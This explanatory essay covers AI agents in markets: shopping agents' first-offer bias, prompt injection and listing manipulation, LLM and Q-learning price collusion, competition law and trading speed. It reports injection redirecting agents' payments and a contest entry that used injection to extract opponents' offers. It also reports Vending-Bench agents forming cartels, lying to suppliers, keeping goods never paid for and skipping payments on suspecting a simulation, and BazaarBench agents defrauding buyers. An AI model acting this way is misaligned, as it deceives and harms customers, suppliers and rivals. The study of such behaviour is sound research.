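The manipulations had practically no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and the manipulating business typically got fewer than one of three possible payments. With the stronger injection, however, Gemini's average payments to the honest businesses fell to 1.6 out of 3 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did far worse, and prompt injection could redirect all of their payments. The two small models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or popularity.

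The stronger injection combined a planted instruction with false alarms about competitors, so it relied partly on persuasion. Gemini had resisted the false alarms and the plain instruction when each came alone. Urgency may have made the instruction more convincing, but a test with only one stronger version can't show which part was responsible for its effect.

### Taking the first offer

The most general weakness in the study was a *first-proposal bias*, which the other side could exploit without making a false statement. Agents tended to accept the first offer they received without comparing later ones. Across models and markets, they chose the first of three offers in 60% to 100% of purchases. The table gives the shares that Microsoft published for five models.

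| Customer's agent | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

All these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each row may describe as few as 15 purchases. That is enough to show that the first offer has a large advantage, but too few to support the study's estimate that answering first is worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering last. The estimate would change a lot if the third offer won two purchases instead of one.

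It is also unclear how much customers lost in this test when agents took the first offer. If the three offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a companion test of search order, they lost nothing. But the agents were told to find the lowest price that met the whole request, and an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't know whether it has done so. Welfare fell as lists got longer, which suggests that taking the first offer does hurt customers when early offers are bad.

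A seller who knows about the bias has less reason to compete on price. Suppose two restaurants sell the same plate for $11, which costs each of them $7 to make. A hundred agents ask both for an offer, and each restaurant answers first half of the time. Each sells 50 plates and earns $200. One of them could cut its price to $10, or spend $50 on faster software and always answer first. The table gives its profit in two cases, one where all the agents compare the two offers and one where 90% take the first offer and 10% compare. Agents that compare choose the cheaper plate, and split evenly if the prices are equal.

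| Restaurant's choice | All agents compare | 90% take the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $200 | $200 |
| Cut the price by $1 | $300 | $165 |
| Pay $50 to answer first | $150 | $330 |

In this example, speed becomes the better investment once about 43% of agents take the first offer, and the price cut no longer pays for itself once more than two thirds do. An agent that compares three equal offers will pick the first a third of the time, so Sonnet 4.5's first-offer rate of 93.3% would fit an agent that skips the comparison in 90% of purchases. The lowest rate in the study, GPT-4.1's 60% with contractors, would fit an agent that skips it in 40%.

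The other restaurant will probably copy whatever works. If both cut their prices, each earns $150 and the customers save a total of $100. If both buy faster software, each also earns $150, but the $100 goes to the software supplier instead. Traders on financial exchanges pay for speed for a similar reason.

### A competition between prompts

In Microsoft's market, researchers chose the sellers' tactics. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked people to invent their own in an open competition, for which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Entrants practised by haggling over a used lamp, then got results from a test they hadn't seen in advance, which involved a used table. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment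 contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents.

The researchers scored agents on how much they got for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how quickly they finished and how the other agent rated the experience. They also had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). For each outcome, they then estimated

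outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error

so that b₁ gives the effect associated with warmth among equally dominant agents.

Warm agents earned more on average, but only because they reached more deals. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. For instance, a warm agent that reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earned 9 points from each deal would average 8.1 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reached a deal in 70% and earned 10 points from each would average 7. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Its opponents often walked away, and it gained little. "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport and then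 use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, did well both at reaching deals and at getting good terms.

Warmth lies somewhere between persuasion and the exploitation of a bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found that gratitude and positive language were associated with more deals, even though thanking an agent gives it no reason to accept $60 for a chair. The models may have learned from human text that friendly conversations end in agreement. However, the researchers didn't assign warmth at random, and people who ask for a friendly agent may also write better prompts in other ways. A stronger test would use one set of prompts and change only the tone.

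Some entrants tried to extract the other agent's private information. One entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to get its opponents to disclose the offers they planned to make. When an opponent then made a worse offer than the one it had disclosed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The entry was among the best at getting value for itself.

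In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, by contrast, agents that knew the other side's limit usually got a smaller share than their opponents. Inject+Voss may have succeeded because it had a rule for using what it learned, while the grocery agents had only the limit. But nobody ran the entry without the injection, so part of its success may be due to the questions.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on opponents' ratings, which hurt its overall result because the competition counted them. In a market where the parties never meet again and nobody publishes ratings, the same tactic would not have hurt it. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, so they couldn't observe whether a reputation for such attacks drives partners away.

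The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation rather than attacks. Before each negotiation, its prompt made the model write out its goals, priorities, walk-away point and a guess at what the other side wanted, all hidden from the opponent. NegoMate earned the most points in the rental and employment negotiations and received the second-highest ratings, so an agent can protect its private information and still leave the other side satisfied.

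### Listings written for agents

A shop can influence a buyer's agent through its listings, without negotiating. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight products on a page, randomly changed the products' positions and badges, and had language models buy one product.

In a logit model of the choices, each feature of a listing multiplies the odds of a sale by e^b, where b is estimated from the data. For Claude Sonnet 4, b was 1.06 for an "Overall Pick" badge, so the badge multiplied the odds by about 2.9. If a product has a 10% chance of being chosen (odds of 1 to 9), the badge raises that chance to 24.3%. The table shows the results of three changes to such a product.

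| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The same model can be used to calculate the price increase that each advantage would offset. Sonnet 4's coefficient for the logarithm of the price was −1.62, so a seller who gained the badge could multiply its price by e^(1.06/1.62), or about 1.92, and keep the same chance of a sale. Moving from the second row of the page to the first offset roughly a doubling of the price with Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and an increase of about 17% with Gemini.

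Badges and ratings carry information about quality in a real shop, so responding to them is not necessarily a bias. Position can carry information too, if the shop puts its best products at the top. But in plain text lists, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini the third, and this difference is hard to explain as a judgement about quality. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, though some of the position effect remained.

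Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft had found almost no effect of search order in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two results may be compatible, because the Microsoft test had only three businesses, and an agent that can write to all three has less need to choose from the list. The order in which the businesses replied mattered instead.

Sellers can respond by rewriting their descriptions. In a further experiment, a second language model received the page and the sales shares of all eight products, then rewrote one description to appeal more to the buyer's agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In three quarters of the cases the share did not change significantly, but in some of the others it rose sharply, such as by 21.8 points for a mousepad sold to GPT-4.1.

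For a product that competes for 1,000 sales a month, a gain of 5 points is 50 extra sales from a few minutes' work. Those sales come from competitors, who can also rewrite their descriptions, and if everyone's rewriting worked equally well the gains would cancel out. Sellers would also have to keep redoing the work, because an update to a model can change which products it prefers. The study changed only one description at a time, so it didn't test what happens when competing sellers all rewrite theirs.

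A rewritten description may help the buyer if it brings out relevant facts. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested the effects of facts and praise separately. Agents chose between software tools, such as two weather services, from short descriptions. Adding several phrases of unverifiable praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a verifiable specification. In an earlier round, all five models favoured sales language over a neutral description, and a warning in the prompt changed the behaviour of only one. When the descriptions were identical, the tool listed first had a share about 72 points higher, although Claude preferred the one listed second.

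A seller of tools therefore gains as much from claiming to be "world-class" as from documenting what its product does, and the claim takes less work. *Advertising to Agents* proposes that registries, the catalogues where agents look up tools, should list capabilities and limits in fixed fields, hide sales text from the agent while it chooses, and shuffle the order of the listings. A marketplace that earns money from placement has less reason to do this. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models platforms and sellers that both profit from the biases of shopping agents. According to a figure it cites, 77% of choices go to products in the top half of a page.

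### Do newer models resist more?

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and developers have had time to fix the weaknesses. The results already suggest some improvement, since prompt injection could take all of GPT-4o's payments but had practically no effect on the newer Sonnet 4.5. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do, and a low position on the page reduced a product's chance of being inspected by less than it does with people. Position affected the final choice mainly for agents running at low reasoning effort. A principal may thus get some resistance by paying for more computation, while people who use the cheapest settings stay exposed.

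But a model that resists one form of exploitation may not resist another. Sonnet 4.5 withstood every manipulative text in Microsoft's market but took the first offer in 93.3% of purchases. The praise experiments date from May 2026. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, also from 2026, planted biases in shopping, hiring and paper-review choices. It concluded that biases easily sway the recommendations of the models it tested, which included Gemini 3 Pro.

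Ordinary fraud also works on newer agents. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold for 30 days. It then put a chosen model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week, sometimes with instructions to exploit other traders. The other 80 ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the 20 agents' agreed sales were completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. With instructions to exploit, the share was 33.4%, and it reached 55.5% when the chosen model was GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never had.

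The market's design is partly to blame, because buyers could inspect goods at a meeting but not before a shipment. But agents also confirmed purchases before the scheduled delivery, though no rule required it. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether agents took the first offer they received.

Repeating Microsoft's first-offer test on current models would show whether they are now more likely to wait for a better offer. The later offers should be better by a known amount, such as a second restaurant charging 5%, 10% or 20% less than the first, to show how large a saving agents give up by not waiting. Running each model at low and high reasoning effort would show how much extra computation it takes to get an agent to wait. Repeating the manipulation tests would require new texts, because developers may have trained their models to resist the published ones. Testers should also be free to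 revise a text after it fails, as a real attacker would.

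## Price collusion without an agreement

Competition protects a buyer's agent even if it bargains badly, because a seller who asks too much can lose the sale to a rival. That protection disappears when the rivals charge the same high price. An agent that waits for offers from three restaurants, compares them and ignores every planted instruction will still overpay if all three ask $15 for a meal that would cost $11 under competition.

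Sellers can arrive at such prices in four ways:

- In an *explicit cartel*, they agree with each other on prices, or on who will sell what to whom.
- In *tacit collusion*, they make no agreement, but each keeps its price above the competitive level because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't.
- In a *hub-and-spoke arrangement*, they coordinate through a common partner, such as a supplier of pricing software, without dealing with each other directly.
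- In a *failure to compete*, their agents charge high prices because they haven't discovered that a lower price would earn more.

Two petrol stations on the same road might both charge €1.80 a litre for different reasons. If the owners agreed on that price by telephone, they are running a cartel. If they have never spoken, but each holds its price because it believes the other would match a cut, they are colluding tacitly. If both follow the advice of one software firm that sees both stations' sales, that firm may be the hub of a hub-and-spoke cartel. If each station uses a crude pricing program that has hardly ever tried €1.70, the price stays high only because the programs have too little data on lower prices.

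Tacit collusion and a failure to compete look the same from outside, since both produce high prices without any messages between the agents. One way to tell them apart is to cut the price at one station and see how the other responds. If the agents are tacitly colluding, the other station retaliates and the cut eventually loses money, but if they are failing to compete, the cut is profitable. Better software should therefore fix a failure to compete, but it may make tacit collusion more stable.

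### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose each station earns €1,500 a day when both charge the high price, and €1,000 when they compete. A station that undercuts the other earns €2,200 a day until the other responds. Both follow the rule of charging the high price until one undercuts, and the competitive price from then on.

With a discount factor of δ per day, a station that keeps to the high price earns

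15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

and a station that undercuts earns 22 once and 10 from then on:

22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is at least as good if 15 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, which gives

δ ≥ (22 − 15) / (22 − 10) = 0.58

In general, collusion holds if the discount factor is at least (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit). At a discount factor of 0.9, colluding is worth 150 and undercutting 112. At 0.5, colluding is worth 30 and undercutting 32, so sellers do better by undercutting and the high price does not last.

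At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor for one day is above 0.999, so impatience alone would almost never prevent collusion. Collusion usually fails for other reasons, such as a rival being slow to notice a price cut. If the rival takes k periods to respond, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.58. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week, collusion survives a delay of five weeks but not six. Pricing software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of this delay, which is one reason economists worry about it.

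Collusion is also harder with more sellers. If n firms sell identical goods, share the monopoly profit equally and earn nothing under competition, the formula gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. A known final day makes collusion harder still, because nobody can retaliate after it. Every seller therefore undercuts on that day, which leaves no future profit to protect on the day before, so sellers undercut then too, and so on back to the first day.

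The formula only shows when collusion *can* last. Competing every day is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. Two owners could agree on a high price and a threat over the phone, but it is much less obvious how two programs that can't talk would arrive at the same ones.

### How a program can learn to retaliate

Economists first studied this with *Q-learning*, a method for learning by trial and error what each action is worth. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an action. In a pricing game, the situation is usually the prices that both sellers charged last time, and the action is the program's next price. Each entry, called Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-known prices afterwards. The program repeats five steps:

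1. It looks up the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries one at random, which is called exploration.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the entry it used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new situation).
5. It lowers the chance of exploration slightly and starts again.

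The learning rate α sets how far a single experience can change an entry. With the petrol stations' profits and a discount factor of 0.95, colluding for ever is worth 300 and competing for ever is worth 200. Suppose a program's table wrongly values undercutting at 250. The program undercuts, earns 22 and starts a price war, in which its best entry is 200. That outcome is worth 22 + 0.95 × 200 = 212, so with α at 0.15 the entry falls to 244.3. If a price war follows every time, the entry will approach 212, below the 300 from keeping the price high. The program will then have learned not to undercut, although nobody told it about retaliation or even that it has a rival.

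But a program can learn this only if its rival has also learned to retaliate. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) tested whether two such programs could learn it from each other in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profits was about 1.92.

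The researchers measured the result by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 if the two sellers earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. The pricing programs typically reached gains between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main example the gain was 0.85, which means a profit of about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 for a perfect cartel. The gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

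High profits alone could have come from a failure to compete rather than collusion, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices in steps and were back near the old level within about five to seven periods. This punishment was temporary, unlike the permanent one in the formula, but in nearly all cases it made the original price cut unprofitable.

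### Doubts about the Q-learning results

In the main example, the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changes its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changes it every five minutes would need eight. Costs and customers would change long before then, and the shop would lose money by trying random prices in the meantime. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm in detail in 2022 and concluded that it gave no immediate reason for alarm.

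Calvano and colleagues reply that firms can train their programs in simulation before using them. This answers the objection about cost, but rival firms would train their programs separately, and a threat works only if the other side has learned to respond to it. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found in 2022 that collusion learned in training broke down when programs met rivals they hadn't trained with, though it could survive if the programs had fewer strategies to choose from. Meylahn and den Boer offered a different reply by designing an algorithm that provably reaches high prices against a copy of itself and still responds sensibly to other rivals. But a firm that installs such an algorithm has chosen to collude, so their result doesn't show that ordinary software would collude by accident.

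Another doubt is that a program may stay at a high price because it stopped exploring too early, after trying the low price only a few times and at bad moments. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov call this "collusion by mistake". John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found support for it by changing the fourth step so that the program also calculated what other prices would have earned and updated the entries for those prices. Prices then moved much closer to the competitive level.

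The forced price cut test is good evidence that Calvano and colleagues' programs had learned to punish. It doesn't show that every high price in this literature has the same cause, so it would be reasonable to ask for the same test before calling any other result tacit collusion.

### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into a market much like Calvano and colleagues' and let them set prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw past prices, sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written for itself earlier. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although no prompt mentioned collusion.

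The prompts differed only slightly. One told the agent to put long-run profit first, and the other added a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the reminder charged less, but still more than the competitive price. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which reused the two prompts with GPT-4o, calls them "collusive" and "competitive". A shop owner could write either one without thinking about collusion.

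The agents' plans often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war, which suggests that they expected retaliation. But a model trained on text about price wars could also be imitating a cautious manager, just as agents may bluff because people do. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says the study matters because language models avoid two limitations of Q-learning, which needs long training and which rivals may be able to exploit. It defines *autonomous algorithmic collusion* as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without people having designed them to collude. That definition is convenient for experimenters, but it covers both tacit collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and a failure to compete, which involves no such threat.

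*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most experiments pair identical or nearly identical agents, while real rivals use different models, prompts and data. This matters because the retaliation condition has to hold for every seller. If one station's agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other's has 0.5, the less patient agent will undercut, however patient the other is. Identical agents also find the same price more easily because they tend to reason alike.

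Other experiments studied auctions, where bidders collude by bidding low. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning programs settled on low bids when the winner paid its own bid, but not when it paid the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's auction. Telling the bidders afterwards what bid would have won made them compete again. Fish and colleagues found that their results for language models extended to auctions.

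Ryan Lin and colleagues studied *market division* in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two firms run by agents decided how much of each of several goods to sell. The agents came to specialise without being told to collude, each dominating some of the goods. But a firm that makes one good more cheaply would also move towards it under competition, so only specialisation beyond the competitive outcome counts as collusion.

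Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let sellers' agents send each other messages in a simulated exchange. The messages made collusion more likely. The tendency to collude also varied between models and with pressure from supervisors in the scenario. Sellers who discuss their prices and then keep to what they discussed have made an agreement, so this collusion is no longer tacit. Still, the results show how readily agents move from tacit collusion to agreement once they can message each other.

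### Vending-Bench Arena

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test of this kind run by the company Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In the solo version it starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents can email each other, trade and transfer money. They know that their rivals are AI models, but not which ones, because the agents use human names.

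Price-fixing appeared early. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. The table shows three later rounds.

| Round in 2026 | Final balances | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ahead of Claude Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
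| July | About $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7 | None |

Because the June round had only five games, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as large, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

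Fable 5's behaviour seemed deliberate. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

These cartels were often unstable. Reece (2026), recounting a TechCrunch article on the July round, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. All three agents paid $1.50 a bottle. If customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest, three agents charging $2.15 each sell 30 and earn $19.50 a day, while an agent that drops to $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60. With competitive profits near zero, the retaliation condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.66, which an agent that can change its prices daily should easily meet.

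Sol probably cheated anyway because of the game's goal. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's mission was to make more money than the others. However patient it is, an agent that cares only about its lead gains nothing from a price that makes everyone equally rich, but it gains a lot from a day when it earns $57.60 and its rivals earn nothing. The game also ends after a year, which weakens any threat of retaliation. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Real firms mostly want profit rather than a lead over one rival, so their agents' cartels might last longer.

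The agents also faced no penalties. They could report misconduct to the management, but always got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes.

In the September round, by contrast, no agents formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counted about thirty occasions on which Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it, so the model had not overlooked the opportunity. All three agents ended with more money than the July winner, which suggests that they didn't need a cartel to do well. The comparison is rough, since the agents were different and may also have bought their stock more cheaply. The final balances also don't rule out tacit collusion, because they don't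 show how far prices were above the competitive level.

The same agents lied to their suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match $2.45, then told another supplier that it already had that price, when its real price was $2.55. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, also kept goods that it had never paid for.

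Lying clearly helped in the soda purchase, but it doesn't seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, made $15,515 on average in the solo test, the most of any model at the time. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Opus 5.5 made $9,235.

It is hard to know how far any of this would carry over to a real business, because the models may realise they are being tested. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in the solo test, remembered the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. Such suspicion could make a model behave better or worse than it would in a real shop. Fable 5, for example, reasoned in June that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation.

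### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence concerns older pricing software rather than language models. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (working paper 2020, journal version 2024).

The records don't show which stations bought the software. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden, lasting change in how a station set its prices, such as more changes per day and faster responses to rivals, and used the date of that change as the date of adoption. Because stations that adopt may also differ from others in ways that affect profits, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by its brand as a whole, which an individual station's circumstances can hardly influence.

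In the working paper, adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. This suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations understand their customers, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be a little over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank.

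Margins in these two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay fits programs that gradually learn to stop undercutting each other, and it is hard to explain if the software was designed to raise prices. But the data can't establish why the undercutting stopped, because nobody could force a station to cut its price and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulations. If both stations used the same supplier's software, the supplier might also have acted as a hub. Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown have shown that software can also raise prices merely by reacting faster than a rival. A slower seller that knows its rival will instantly match or beat any price cut has little reason to make one, even if neither side threatens a price war.

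Economists have found similar patterns among simulated trading programs in financial markets, where the programs hold back their orders instead of their price cuts.

### What competition law prohibits

In the United States and the European Union, whether a price breaks competition law depends mainly on whether rivals agreed on it, and much less on how high it is.

| Cause of high prices | United States | European Union |
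|---|---|---|
| Explicit cartel | Illegal in itself, and a crime | Illegal, with large fines |
| Hub and spoke | Illegal if the rivals knowingly coordinate through the hub; pooling confidential data can also be illegal | Illegal if the rivals know of the scheme and go along with it |
| Tacit collusion | Lawful on its own | Lawful on its own |
| Failure to compete | Lawful | Lawful |

Agreeing to fix prices is illegal even when software carries out the agreement. In 2015 the US Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, for agreeing with other sellers to program their pricing software to coordinate prices. If two companies told their agents to do what the Arena's agents did, the case would be just as simple. The law is less clear if a company told its agent only to make money and the agent proposed the cartel itself. Companies are already liable for employees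 who fix prices against orders, and a court could extend that rule to agents. A proposal that the rival refuses can also cause legal trouble, because the US Federal Trade Commission treats invitations to collude as unfair competition.

American judges leave tacit collusion alone partly because they don't know what remedy to order. They can't sensibly tell a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that software changes this, because an authority can test a pricing program in a way that it can't test a manager's mind, and could ban programs that punish price cuts. But matching a rival's lower price is also ordinary competition. A test would have to distinguish a program that cuts its price to win customers from one that does so to punish a rival's price cut. A language model's response to such a test may also change with a few words in its prompt.

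Hub-and-spoke cases have produced most of the recent law. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica showed in 2022 how landlords used it, and the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases, which the software used to advise their competitors. A landlord who knows that the building across the street is full can raise rents with little fear of losing tenants. The landlords didn't need to talk to each other, because each could deal with RealPage alone.

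Under the settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may no longer use competitors' sensitive information to set rents. It must also stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). According to ProPublica, RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

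The landlords have settled one after another. The judge approved the deal with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and Mealey's (2026) reported a final judgment for LivCor in July. In a separate class action by renters, 27 landlords and managers agreed to settlements totalling about $141 million, according to the property news outlet The Real Deal (2025). These deals change how the software works, but they leave the legal question open. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), for example, contains no finding or admission of wrongdoing.

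Rivals do not break the law merely by sharing a supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, holding that the separate licences did not restrain trade. Unlike RealPage's software, it had not pooled the hotels' confidential data. European law can apply even when the shared supplier handles no such data. In the Eturas case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts. The EU's highest court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless it objected. Rival firms whose agents all run on one provider's model raise a related problem, even if none has asked for pricing advice.

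Two American states have gone further than the federal settlement. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several of them. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech because it bans even advice based on public data. California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

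California's law would be easy to apply to a software supplier that pressures landlords to adopt the rents it recommends. It would do little about two petrol stations whose separately bought programs have learned to respond to every price cut with one of their own, because the stations have no agreement and no shared algorithm. An Arena-style cartel would be easier to prosecute than most human ones, since the agents make their offers by email and often write in their reasoning that what they are about to do is illegal.

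## Automated trading systems: races for speed, front-running and crashes

Financial exchanges have let programs compete for longer than petrol stations, which have used them to set prices against each other for about ten years. By the late 2000s, high-speed trading firms had taken over most of the work of quoting prices to investors (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Their programs exchange orders rather than sentences, but a program can still gain at another's expense by being faster, by trading ahead of an order it anticipates, or by placing orders it is programmed to cancel.

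### How a faster program picks off a stale quote

An *order book* lists the buy and sell orders waiting for a match. Most exchanges process messages continuously, one at a time, in the order they arrive. A *market maker* is a firm that keeps both a buy order and a sell order in the book and earns the difference between their prices, the *spread*.

Suppose a share is worth £10.00. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. An investor who buys the 1,000 shares pays a penny more than each is worth, so the market maker earns £10. Then the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm can see that the share is now worth £10.04.

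1. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now *stale*, because it is 3p too cheap.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same moment, nine rival firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
3. The exchange takes the ten messages one by one. If all the firms are equally fast, the cancellation has one chance in ten of coming first.
4. Otherwise, a rival buys 1,000 shares at £10.01 and can resell them at £10.04. It gains £30, and the market maker loses £30.

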